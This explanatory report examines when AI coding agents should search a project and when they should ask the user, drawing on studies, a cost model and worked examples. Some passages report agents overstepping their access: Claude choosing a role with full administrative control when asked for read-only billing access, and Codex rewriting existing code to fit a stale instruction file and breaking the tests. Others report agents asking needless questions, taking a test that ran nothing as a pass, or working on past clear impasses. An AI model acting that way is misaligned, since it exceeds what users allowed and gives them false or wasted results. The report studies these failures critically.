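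The word "rightly" excludes mistaken answers. If two users with identical files name different spreadsheet libraries from memory, at least one is wrong, because the files load the same library. But if one wants sales before refunds and the other wants sales after refunds, both can be right. The test also picks out facts the files don't record, since one user's accounts department may be about to change its software while the other's is not.

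The test does not determine whether a question is worth asking. For example, two users could rightly prefer different colors for the header row, but neither might want to be asked about it.

Old preferences are harder to sort. Suppose the project instruction file says that last year the user chose Excel files over plain text for all exports. Both imaginary users have this note, but one of them might have changed their mind since. Taken literally, the test would make the agent ask about every recorded preference again, so recording them would be pointless. It works better if the agent checks whether the note covers the present decision and whether anything relevant has visibly changed. This note covers all exports, so if nothing has changed, the agent can follow it without asking and mention it in the final message in case the user disagrees.

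Code can also follow a convention that nobody chose. Suppose all the existing exports put the month first in dates because the first programmer copied an American example and later programmers copied the first. The agent can discover this pattern, but not whether a new export should follow it. The user might want the new file to match the others, or might welcome the chance to change the format so that a British accounts department doesn't read 3 April as 4 March.

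Strictly, then, the date format is a question for the user, but the companies lean toward having the agent follow what the project already does. OpenAI gives "which UI component should we use?", meaning which ready-made button or menu, as an example of a question Codex should not ask if exploration can make the answer clear. Zed tells its agent to keep to the style of the existing code and to prefer patterns the project already uses. This is a sensible default, because most users would answer "the same as everywhere else" and find the question annoying. It is less sensible when there are signs that the convention is an accident, such as British addresses throughout the project, or when following the convention could mislead someone. Both are true of the dates, so the agent should ask.

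If an answer could differ between two users with identical files, the agent cannot find it by searching the project, but the user may not know it either. For example, the agent may need to know whether the accounts department's software accepts files larger than ten megabytes, and the user may never have sent the department a file that large. If the agent asks for a yes or no, the user may guess, and the agent will then treat the guess as a fact. It is better to ask whether the user knows and, if not, who would.

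Suppose an agent's own login to the sales database fails, and it finds a colleague's administrator password in an old settings file. The agent needs to know whether it may use the password. The two imaginary users could rightly differ on that, even though the password itself is the same for both and so might seem to be a discoverable fact. The agent should report that its login failed and ask for access. It should probably also mention the password in the old file, since leaving it there is a security problem.

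Agents sometimes take more access than the user intended. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data. It chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check caught the mismatch. Claude treated the access it could obtain as access the user had agreed to, an error similar to using someone else's password after stumbling on it.

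### Eight questions sorted

The table applies the test to eight more questions that could come up while the agent works on the sales report.

| Question | Where to get the answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which settings file controls when the report runs? | The files | Identical files give both users the same schedule. |
| Does the export work for customer names with accents? | A test | A trial export would give both users the same result. |
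| How many rows fit in one Excel sheet? | The documentation | The limit is the same for everyone. |
| Should the file open on the totals or on the list of sales? | The user | This is a preference, and either choice is correct. |
| Should a change to the database go out now or with the next release? | The user | This is a trade-off. The agent can describe the risk, but the user decides whether the speed is worth it. |
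| May the agent delete last year's export files? | The user | This needs permission, even if the agent is able to delete them. |
| Why are there no sales for the second week of March? | The files, then the user | A log may show that an import failed. Otherwise the shop may have closed that week, which the user would know. |
| Which of two customer lists is the current one? | The files, then perhaps the user | If only one list is still changing, it is probably the current one. If both are, the agent should ask. |

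The agent cannot sort the last two questions until it has looked. The reason for the missing sales is a discoverable fact if it is in the log and unrecorded knowledge if it isn't. This is a good argument for Baumann's rule that Codex should explore at least once before asking anything. Because the question is worded the same way in both cases, a reader cannot always tell from it alone whether the agent was over-asking.

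### Why Claude Code stops work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on why an agent stops in practice, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Claude itself analyzed each pause with the surrounding conversation and grouped similar reasons. The researchers then merged some closely related groups and edited their names.

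The third column below applies the two-users test to Anthropic's groups, which Anthropic did not sort in this way.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Who could probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user, if the approaches are all really open |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent, if it could run the test or read the log itself |
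| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user, unless the files make the meaning clear |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user |

The four reasons other than diagnostics account for 71 percent of the stops, and all four appear to be matters for the user. Some of those stops may still have been unnecessary. For example, Claude may have offered a choice between approaches when the rest of the project already used one of them. A request to "fix the export bug" sounds vague but is clear enough if the project's list of known bugs contains only one about exports.

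Agents can't get some diagnostic results themselves, such as how a page looks on the user's phone or what a log contains on a server they can't open. Requests for diagnostics are therefore not all over-asking, though they look like the most obvious case because agents can run tests. Anthropic does not report how many of these stops Claude could have avoided by running a command. Where Claude lacked a tool or a connection, providing one would let it find the answer itself, so these stops may become a smaller share as agents get more access.

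Anthropic's list of common reasons has no separate entry for unrecorded knowledge or contradictions. Claude may have counted them as vague requests, they may be in the remaining 8 percent, or Claude may have failed to notice them. A matching sample of 500,000 interruptions by users gives some support to the last possibility, since the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Some of that context was presumably in files that Claude had not read and some only in the user's head, but the figures do not separate the two.

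Anthropic also found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It interprets this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the result. If users turn on Plan Mode for their hardest tasks, Claude will ask more on those tasks partly because its instructions in that mode encourage questions.

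All of these figures are also limited to one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, and to late 2025 and early 2026. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking it against the underlying conversations.

The share for approvals is probably out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action instead of the user and blocks risky ones. Anthropic argued that approval had become a habit, because users accepted 97 percent of permission requests. In an experiment, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The automated check blocked the same command in 89 percent of cases. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason than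 real users to be careful. Still, their refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which suggests that frequent questions get worse answers.

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have read the plans more carefully than the permission requests, or the plans may have contained more to disagree with. Either way, Claude learned much more from these answers than from the answers to permission requests.

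Permission depends partly on whether a command is dangerous, and an automated check can judge that well in the user's place, since two users with identical files would mostly agree. The check is worse at judging whether this user wants the action, because a safe action can still differ from what the user asked for. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, complained that Claude Code had been going off in directions Milco never approved, and traced this to a statement in its system prompt that the user "cannot answer questions mid-task".

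## Where to look first, and how far to trust what is found

A project can easily contain several answers to the same question, such as one in its manual, another in its code and a third in a discussion from two years ago. An agent searching the project therefore needs to know where to start and which answer to believe.

### A search order for agents

The following order is a proposal, not an established standard. It starts with sources that are quick to read and close to the task.

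1. The request and the conversation so far. They are the best evidence of what the user wants, and the agent already has them.
2. The project instruction file, for rules and conventions such as which command runs the tests.
3. The code, tests and settings, for what the program does now.
4. The documentation for the installed version of any outside software, for what that software does by default.
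5. The history of changes and reported problems, for when and sometimes why somebody made the program work as it does.
6. Messages and past work that the user lets the agent read, for decisions that nobody copied into the project.
7. The web, for standards, laws and known faults in other people's software.
8. A read-only experiment, for behavior that the agent cannot predict confidently from reading.

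An agent doesn't have to work through all eight. It can go straight to the source most likely to have the answer, and it can run a three-second test before reading a long manual.

Raymond and Moen's forum steps begin with the archives and the web and end with the source code. This order suits a community that wants to avoid repeated questions and whose newcomers may not be able to read code. For an agent, the source code moves up to third place because the agent can read it quickly and it is what runs. The project's history moves down because it describes how the project used to work, and the web moves down because it usually contains nothing about this project. Asking a skilled friend drops out because an agent that writes to the user's colleagues is already asking people.

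Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Know Before Fix* for searching the project before the web. They took 116 software problems that an agent had failed to solve and had a model write the one question most relevant to solving each. About 71 percent of the questions concerned how the existing code worked, 18 percent its design rules, 8 percent where things were, and only 3 percent outside software or standards. The model could see the tests for the correct solution when it wrote the questions, and every problem came from a report about existing code, so the web may matter more for other kinds of work.

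Lin and colleagues then built a system in which one model writes two questions about the project and separate agents answer them by exploring it without changing anything. Each answer must cite specific files or functions, and an agent that can't find enough evidence must report that. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the system raised the share of 500 problems solved from 58.4 to 62.2 percent and the average cost per problem from 2.4 to 5.4 cents.

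The instruction file can also direct the agent to other sources. If it lists only file names, without explaining what each document is for, the agent may ignore a document or open it needlessly, according to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026).

### Questions that agents could have answered themselves

Agents often ask about things the user has already told them. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 74 website tasks, such as ordering food or booking a stay. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who put each task in their own words and sometimes left out a requirement. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53 percent were about a requirement the user had already stated, 24 percent were about one the user had omitted, and 23 percent were about neither.

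Some of the 53 percent were probably reasonable. When users asked to review something before the agent acted, agents asked a question in 78 percent of cases, mostly to confirm. "Shall I send this?" concerns a requirement the user has already stated, but the user asked for that check. Other repeated questions are harder to defend. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) lists several kinds, including reopening a settled choice in different words, asking the user to confirm a correct inference, and asking "sum, average, or count?" when the request implies which one. Rereading the conversation takes an agent almost no effort and should prevent many of these.

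*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents asked for something that the code would have shown. The study shortened the descriptions of 500 real software problems and required each agent to question a simulated user, who had the full description and knew which files needed changing. An agent can find those files by searching, so the study classed this information as redundant. Agents got it from the user in 9 percent of problems with Claude Sonnet 3.5, 12 percent with the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 31 percent with Deepseek-v2. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had to ask something, so the rates may not hold for current agents that choose when to ask.

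The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find, with about four questions per problem. Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately. Qwen averaged six questions but gained only slightly more information than Claude Sonnet 4, by a measure that compares the text before and after the answers. Qwen also sometimes searched for file locations the user had already provided, which wasted the user's effort.

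Asking which files to change seemed to help some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60 percent of the problems where it had the file locations and 38 percent of the others, although the two groups may have differed in difficulty. An agent that searches poorly can gain from asking, but only if the user knows the answer. The simulated user always knew which files to change, but real users who report a bug often don't.

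### The business day in a daily sales report

Suppose the user now asks the agent for a daily sales report. The company has shops in London and New York, but the request doesn't mention this. When a New York customer buys something at 11:30 p.m. on 31 March, it is 4:30 a.m. on 1 April in London. The agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The table applies the search order to this example.

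| Source | What the agent finds | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Request and conversation | The user wants "sales for each business day" by 9 a.m. in London | When to deliver the report, but not when a day begins |
| Project instruction file | The database stores times in UTC, the international reference time | How to read the stored times |
| Code, tests and settings | The monthly report uses UTC days, and a New York shop opened last year | The choice of time zone affects the figures |
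| Documentation for the installed reporting software | The software uses UTC unless a programmer changes it | Perhaps nobody chose UTC for the monthly report |
| Change history | Two years ago, a programmer switched the weekly report to London time to match the bank statements | What the accounts department wanted when every shop was in London |
| Permitted messages | The New York manager complains that evening sales appear on the wrong day | Somebody minds, but nobody has made a decision |
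| The web | Advice for both local time and head-office time | Nothing about this company |
| Read-only experiment | Using London days for the New York shop moves 6 percent of last month's sales to another date | The difference is large enough to matter |

The agent now knows how to convert the times and which shop the choice affects. It still doesn't know whether to count a late sale in New York toward that day's total or, going by London time, toward the next day's. Two users with the same files could rightly give different answers, so this is a user-only question. It is also much easier to answer than "Which time zone should I use?", which the agent might have asked at the start. The agent didn't need the web search.

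If the agent had stopped at the code, it would probably have copied UTC from the monthly report. This would have looked like following the project's conventions, but it would have repeated the error the New York manager was complaining about.

### Ambiguities that appear during the search

The agent had no reason to think "business day" was unclear until it found the New York shop. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built the DiscoBench tests around ambiguities like this. DiscoBench has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several web searches to answer. In most cases, Tao and colleagues replaced a detail that identified one person or thing with a detail that several shared. The agent might look for a film by a certain director, for example, and find two that fit. The questions contain 463 ambiguities, including different versions of the same thing,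 unclear criteria for a ranking and factual mistakes.

Models often detected the mistakes more easily than the other ambiguities, probably because the search results contradicted the mistakes. When several candidates all fit, nothing looks wrong, and an agent can continue with the first. The business day is one of these harder ambiguities, because UTC, London time and each shop's local time all produce a believable report.

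Agents that searched and then asked the simulated user got past the ambiguous point 93.4 percent of the time. The success rate was 56.5 percent for agents that guessed after little searching and 51.9 percent for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. Tao and colleagues think the repeated searching often meant that an agent had noticed several candidates but failed to ask about them.

The comparison somewhat favors asking, because Tao and colleagues designed each ambiguity to be resolved by a single clue from the user. Agents may also have searched longest on the hardest points. How long to keep searching is therefore a separate problem, but more searching could not supply a detail that only the user had.

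A correct result doesn't prove that the agent found the answer either. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents had to choose an item on a website from a request and images taken from the user's point of view. Reviewers examined 78 successful runs on tasks that called for clarification, and in 69 the agent had picked the right item while at least two candidates were still possible. Users who see the right item have no reason to suspect a guess, and may trust the agent too much next time.

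### Outdated documentation and answers

Documentation can go out of date without anyone noticing. When a programmer renames part of a program, code that still uses the old name usually fails and somebody fixes it, but an old name in a manual causes no error message. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, looked for names that documentation still mentioned after programmers had deleted them from the code. They found at least one in 28.9 percent of the most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 82.3 percent had contained one at some point in their history. An outdated name typically stayed for years. The method does not detect outdated descriptions of code that still exists but now works differently.

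*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) applied a similar check to project instruction files. The check found at least one outdated reference in 23.0 percent of 356 projects. But it flagged only 230 of the 18,048 verifiable references, or 1.3 percent, and a manual review of 50 of those confirmed 32. It also missed references that people had added after creating the file. An agent can usually trust a line in an instruction file, but it should confirm that any file or command the line mentions still exists before relying on it.

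Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three outdated instructions from real projects and had agents fix bugs with each instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. One instruction gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved, and agents used the command in 78 of 80 runs. It found no tests, but the agents had sent its output through a second command that shortened it, and the computer reported that the second command had succeeded. As a result, in 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing.

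The agents usually recovered within a few steps and fixed nearly all the bugs. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the outdated command added about two actions per run. In another of the three cases, agents never used the outdated line because their tasks didn't require it. But no agent corrected the instruction file, so the next agent to need the tests would lose the same time. Agents that find an outdated line should at least tell the user. They should also check how many tests ran before treating a success message as the result of an experiment.

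The harm can be greater when outdated text describes how to write the program. *Codified Context* (2026) reports that outdated documents led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent changes. It also describes a small program that warns the agent at the start of a session if someone has changed the code but not its description.

Many web answers are also out of date from the start. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected 52,177 answers that a commenter had called obsolete. In 58.4 percent of cases the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so the answer was probably obsolete when it was posted. People later updated only about a fifth of obsolete answers. The data come from 2017, and a manual check found that a quarter of the comments didn't identify an obsolete answer. The sample also omits answers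 that went out of date without anyone commenting, so the share that were obsolete from the start is probably lower than 58.4 percent. Still, an agent shouldn't assume that a recent answer is current, and it should read the comments, since they may contain a correction that the answer lacks.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish legacy answers, which still work with older software, from invalid ones, which no longer work. One commenter called an answer obsolete for version 3.0.0 and later of Rails, a toolkit for building websites. In a project that still uses Rails 2, that answer may be correct and a newer one wrong. An agent should therefore check which version the project has installed before searching the web.

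### When the sources disagree

Current agents tend to follow the instruction file when it conflicts with the code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In a quarter of its 80 runs, Codex went further and changed the old code so that it agreed with the file, which left the project failing its tests in 17 of those 20 cases.

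Xu and Wu attribute agents' preference for the instruction file over existing code to the file reaching the model as an instruction, while the code arrives through a tool. Companies train models to give instructions priority over text from tools so that a malicious web page cannot take control of an agent. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to give the existing code precedence and report any inconsistency, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent.

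The effect is impressive, but the sentence isn't always good advice. Xu and Wu treat the file as the outdated source in every project. A real team might have changed its file last week because it wants new code to follow a new convention, in which case the code is outdated. The change history often shows which changed last. Xu and Wu also suggest separating rules from descriptions. The agent should follow a rule, such as "Run the tests before you commit", but it can check a description, such as "We use print for progress messages", against the code.

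Which source to trust depends on what the agent wants to know. A test that actually ran is better evidence of how the program behaves now than the code is, and the code is better evidence than the manual. A recent statement from the user is better evidence of what the user wants than any of these, because code only shows what somebody once chose. The programmer who switched the weekly report to London time made a sensible choice for a company with no shops abroad, but the agent shouldn't treat it as a decision about New York.

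A user's answer can also be factually wrong. In one of the tasks that Li and colleagues tested, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website's data were for 2024, and all four attempts failed. When the agent received the original wording of the task, it asked nothing and succeeded. The failures were partly due to the model simulating the users, which added details that weren't in the task to 78 percent of its answers across the study, but real people also misremember dates. The agent could have checked which years the website covered before asking, and pointed out the mismatch when the answer didn't fit.

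Li and colleagues also tried requiring OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On the simulated users' requests, the average share of requirements it met hardly changed, from 43.4 to 42.1 percent. On 36 action tasks whose original wording was already complete, its success rate fell from 58 to 47 percent because the simulated users added new constraints when it asked. The sample is small, but it suggests that an unnecessary question can make the result worse as well as waste the user's time.

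### What the agent may not search

Raymond and Moen could tell everyone to search the archives because the archives were public. An agent may be able to open its user's e-mail, personnel files and customer records, but the search-first rule doesn't give it permission to read them. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can allow an agent to use a tool freely, require approval each time or forbid it. Configuration files often record these choices. For example, an agent may be free to read files, need approval to change them and have no internet access.

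Such settings limit the agent, but they don't rule out everything the user would object to. Someone who connected their e-mail so that an agent could arrange meetings probably didn't expect it to read about a colleague's illness while looking for a time zone. The agent should keep to messages about the project and ask before going further. It should ask a question the user can answer in ten seconds rather than read private mail to find the answer.

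This restraint can leave an agent without information it needs. Robbes and colleagues cite an observation of 19 developers in which agents were least effective when they lacked the knowledge developers had gained from working on the project. Some of that knowledge is probably in private messages, but the user can often supply the relevant part in a sentence without giving the agent access to the rest.

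A web search sends the query to an outside company, so the agent should leave out customer names, passwords and unannounced plans. Experiments can also disclose information by accident. For example, running the daily sales report as a test might e-mail unfinished figures to the accounts department, so the agent should first make a separate test copy and turn off its e-mail step.

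## When to stop searching and ask

The agent has found no decision about which time zone the daily sales report should use. Nobody may have made one, or it may be in a message the agent hasn't opened. OpenAI requires Codex to make at least one targeted search before it asks, but a minimum doesn't help an agent decide when it has searched enough.

### Time limits at work

Some engineering teams use a time limit to decide when to ask for help. Matt Ringel, a senior network architect at the internet company Akamai, described its "15-minute rule" in a 2013 blog post. Sauers (2013) quotes his short version, "You must try, and then you must ask." College Info Geek, a site for students, summarizes the rule this way: someone who gets stuck has to work on the problem for another 15 minutes, document it as fully as possible, and then ask for help.

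Ringel wanted people to write down their steps, their assumptions and everything they had tried, according to passages reproduced in *Try and Then Ask* (Van Horn, 2013). Colleagues can then help faster, and while writing, the person who is stuck will often see another way to solve the problem.

The rule requires people to try first and then to ask if they are still stuck, because each requirement prevents a different waste. In Intercom's *Supercharge your learning with the 15-minute rule*, a 2021 post, the engineer Martin Brennan recalls learning it from Jeff Gardner, who ran the software company's customer support team. Brennan thinks he would never have learned to solve a bug if he had passed every one on immediately. But some problems would stay unsolved after a whole day of trying, and there is no point in spending three hours on something a colleague could fix in ten minutes. *You only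 learn when you reflect* describes a company with a "twenty-forty rule", under which new employees had to try for at least twenty minutes and ask before forty. According to the post, these numbers probably don't suit every team, but the rule is valuable because it explicitly permits people to ask.

Other teams set only one of the two limits. *The Ten Minute Thinking Rule* (2011) sets a minimum of ten minutes alone with a problem before interrupting anyone, in response to colleagues who asked without thinking first. Xebia's *If you are stuck developing for more than two minutes* sets only a maximum, for colleagues who stay stuck at the screen and won't ask. Neither limit is based on measurements.

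Counting failed searches is a better way for an agent to decide when to ask than counting minutes, because each failure is evidence about whether there is anything to find. In fifteen minutes an agent might read several hundred files, or it might wait for one slow test. A time limit also doesn't depend on what the agent has found. If the agent needs a password that only the user has, fifteen minutes of searching would be wasted, while an agent that has just found the right discussion should probably read to the end of it, even if the time is up.

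### The chance that one more search succeeds

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this idea. The business-day question comes from one of its examples. In that example, a second agent is building a checkout for the same user and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

The model divides time into periods, each long enough for one search or one unit of other work. The agent can search, do work that doesn't depend on the missing answer, or send the user a question. The user is available only in some periods. The model uses two probabilities for the search, one for the user, and four costs. The last column gives the values for a worked example.

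| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the answer is in the records at all | 0.6 |
| α | Chance that one search finds the answer, if it is there | 0.5 |
| a | Chance that the user is available in a given period | 0.5 |
| c | Cost of one search | 0.1 |
| w | Cost of each period of delay | 1 |
| κ | Cost of interrupting the user with a question | varies |
| η | Cost of the user's time in answering | 1 |

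Suppose the records contain the answer for 600 of 1,000 tasks, and each search finds half of the answers that remain. The first search succeeds in 300 of the 1,000 tasks, or 30 percent. Only 300 of the remaining 700 tasks have an answer to find, so the second search succeeds in 150 of the 700, or 21 percent. A third search would succeed in 75 of the remaining 550, or 14 percent.

The general formula follows the same steps. After k failed searches, the answer is still there to be found in a share p(1−α)^k of all tasks, and it was never there in a share 1−p. The next search finds a fraction α of what remains, so its chance of success is

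q(k) = p·α·(1−α)^k / (1 − p + p(1−α)^k)

Whether another search is worthwhile depends on what success would save. Suppose the agent has already sent its question, has nothing else to do, and is waiting for a user who is away. If it finds the answer itself, it saves the user the effort of replying, which costs 1. It also saves the wait. A user who is available half the time takes two periods to respond on average, and each costs 1. Success is therefore worth 3, and the agent should search as long as

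q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the answer is in the records | Chance that the next search finds it | Expected saving from the next search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 27.3% | 13.6% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 15.8% | 7.9% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 8.6% | 4.3% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.07 |

Each search carries a penalty of 0.1, so a fifth search is still just worth making after four failures. After five failures, the agent should stop searching and wait.

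The stopping point depends on both probabilities. If a search finds an existing answer 90 percent of the time instead of 50, the agent should stop after two failures, because a thorough search that finds nothing is strong evidence that the records don't contain the answer. If the answer is 95 percent likely to be in the records, the agent should continue through nine failures. For a user-only question, p is zero, so the agent should ask immediately.

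The formula assumes that every search has a fresh chance of finding the answer. Slightly rewording a query in the same search box doesn't give an agent a fresh chance, so its prospects fall faster than in the table. It should try a different kind of source. For the business-day question, failing to find a decision in the accounts department's messages about the New York shop is much stronger evidence that there is none to find than failing to find one in the program's code, where nobody would have written it.

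### What an interruption costs

Before it sends a question, the agent also has to consider how much the interruption would disrupt the user. A successful search would avoid that disruption, but only if the agent searches before asking.

In the worked example, asking at once and continuing to search while waiting costs 2.48 on average, plus the cost of the interruption. Searching once and asking only if that fails costs 2.96, plus 70 percent of the cost of the interruption, because three first searches in ten succeed. The two options are equal when an interruption costs about 1.6. If it costs less, the agent should ask before searching, even though the first search has the best chance of succeeding.

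More disruptive interruptions justify more searching. Wang and colleagues calculate that the agent should ask after one failed search if the penalty for interrupting is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. With a penalty of 60, the agent searches once more than it would if it were already waiting for a reply, because a successful search would still avoid the interruption.

These figures are in units of one period's delay, so an interruption rated 8 is as bad as finishing the task eight periods late. Interrupting a user who is watching the conversation and expecting questions disturbs them little, while interrupting one who is giving a presentation is much worse. With the same question, an agent could reasonably ask the first user immediately but search three or four times before asking the second.

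Asking sooner when the user is easy to reach departs from the search-first rule, which requires a search regardless. This works only if the agent keeps searching after it asks. Under the 15-minute rule, people try first and then ask, but an agent can do both at once.

### Asking sooner because there is other work

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can have more reason to ask when it still has other work to do, even though it could keep busy without an answer. In their example, one search settles whether the answer is in the records, there is a 50 percent chance that it is, and an interruption carries a penalty of 1. The other values stay the same.

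If the agent has nothing else to do, searching first costs 3.10 on average and asking first costs 3.30, so it should search. If it also has one period of other work, searching first costs 3.60 and asking first costs 3.55, so it should ask. The user can then answer while the agent works, whereas a search would take time away from that work. Asking first raises the chance that the user has to answer from 50 to 75 percent.

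The savings are small, and the reversal in this example occurs only when p is between 0.42 and 0.525. But when the agent could search repeatedly, adding a unit of other work raised the expected number of answers from the user in at least 88 percent of the settings Wang and colleagues tried.

For the daily report, the agent could ask about the business day and meanwhile write the part that e-mails the report by 9 a.m. It could also keep looking for a decision in the messages it is allowed to read. If it finds one, it should withdraw the question.

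Some programs don't allow this, and an agent has to stop searching once it has asked. In the same example, the best choice for such an agent is to search first, at a cost of 3.60, while an agent that can withdraw its question does best to ask first, at a cost of 3.55. The second agent's costs are 0.75 lower for delay and 0.05 lower for searching, but 0.50 higher for interruptions and 0.25 higher for the user's answers. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting with repeated searches, by an average of 1.9 to 6.6 percent depending on the setting. In 19 to 40 percent of settings, the user also answered more questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't judge an agent solely by how rarely it asks.

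Some products already let agents work while a question is open. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, added this in version 2.4 in January 2026. Its agents can keep reading files, editing and running commands, and they use the answer when it arrives. Agents do need a limit on what they can do while waiting. In *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running agents across different devices, an agent can retrieve old records while it waits for a confirmation, but it can't take an action that needs the user's consent until the user has given it. The agent can prepare the daily report's e-mail before the user replies, but if sending it needs approval, the agent has to wait to send it.

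### Several agents and one user

Users who run several agents at once may find several questions waiting for them. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking of these questions based on each task alone, such as by urgency, is always right. Their proof uses three agents that have finished all their other work.

| Agent | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
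| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The user is always available but answers only one question per period. With only A and B waiting, answering A first has a slightly lower total cost (6.10) than answering B first (6.14). When C joins them, it is better to start with B, at a total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. While the user answers B, A searches and will probably find its own answer, which frees the user for C. If the user starts with A, both B and C will probably have to wait.

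Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues compared 3,942 random groups of three tasks and found that adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0 percent of them and changed which question the user should answer first in 0.8 percent. A simple ranking by urgency and by the chance of a successful search would therefore usually be enough.

Calculating the best plan exactly takes too long for large groups, so Wang and colleagues designed an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates the penalty for each task if its agent had the user to itself, then how much the penalty rises for each pair of tasks when they share the user. For example, suppose two agents can only wait for the user, who is available half the time, and their delays carry penalties of 4 and 1 per period. The user should answer the more urgent question first, and the other agent then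 waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. The policy adds up these penalties for all pairs and chooses the actions with the lowest estimated total.

They tested it on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, for which they could also calculate the best possible result.

| Policy | Average cost above the best possible |
|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% |
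| Weigh the costs for each agent separately | 1.24% |
| Always ask, most urgent question first | 30.9% |
| Work until blocked, search once, then ask | 43.1% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% |

Weighing the costs at all accounted for most of the improvement over the simple rules. In these small groups, also taking the other agents into account saved only about another 1 percent on average, but that saving grew to 12 percent with 48 tasks.

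"Search once, then ask" is the closest of these rules to the workplace ones, and it did badly. Agents following it sometimes ran searches that were unlikely to succeed, and they delayed questions that an available user could have answered immediately. This is not quite a fair test of the 15-minute rule, because the simulated agents finished all their other work before they searched. Always asking had the opposite weakness. It came within 6.3 percent of the best result when the user was always available, but was 60.1 percent worse than the best when the user was available only a quarter of the time.

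Wang and colleagues also had an OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that met a delivery deadline the user hadn't stated. A search returned a packet of six documents, including drafts and outdated versions, and the agents judged all 367 packets correctly. Coordination helped most when the user was rarely available and searching was expensive, saving 11.2 percent compared with treating each agent separately. This average comes from only ten groups of tasks and varied widely, but it is close to the 9.4 percent their model predicted. When the user was always available and searching was expensive, coordination made no difference because every agent asked.

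### What the model leaves out

The biggest practical difficulty is that nobody gives a real agent the values of p and α. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows or can estimate them. They tested some errors, such as halving p or misjudging how often the user is available, and the average cost rose to at most 0.74 percent above the best possible. In the worst case it was 10.3 percent above. The errors they tested were fairly mild, though. An agent wrongly convinced that the answer is in the files could search far longer than any of the simulated agents.

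The model also assumes that every answer from the user or a search is correct. In practice either can be wrong, so an agent may need another search to check what it has found. The model also assumes that users answer at most one question per period, and that being available now doesn't make them more likely to be available in the next period. Real users tend to check on their agents for a while and answer several questions together.

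Finally, the simulated agents never guess. They have to get every missing answer from the records or the user, even if it hardly matters. Whether an unresolved point is worth asking about at all is a separate decision. The exact thresholds therefore shouldn't go into an agent's instructions, but two general points still apply to real agents. Each failed search in a likely place makes the next one less worthwhile, and being able to reach the user easily is a reason to ask earlier.

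### Agents that don't stop

Agents often keep working long after they have evidence that they need help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ImpasseBench to measure this. They took 102 programming repairs that an agent could complete and introduced twelve kinds of obstacle, such as files the agent couldn't change or tests it couldn't read. Eight models attempted the repairs, in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

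For each obstacle, the researchers defined in advance what would count as enough evidence. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair a program in a folder that it could read but not change. By the fifth step, it had tried an edit, seen who owned the folder, and failed to change the permissions. It could have concluded then that it needed help from someone with more access, but it continued until it ran out of steps.

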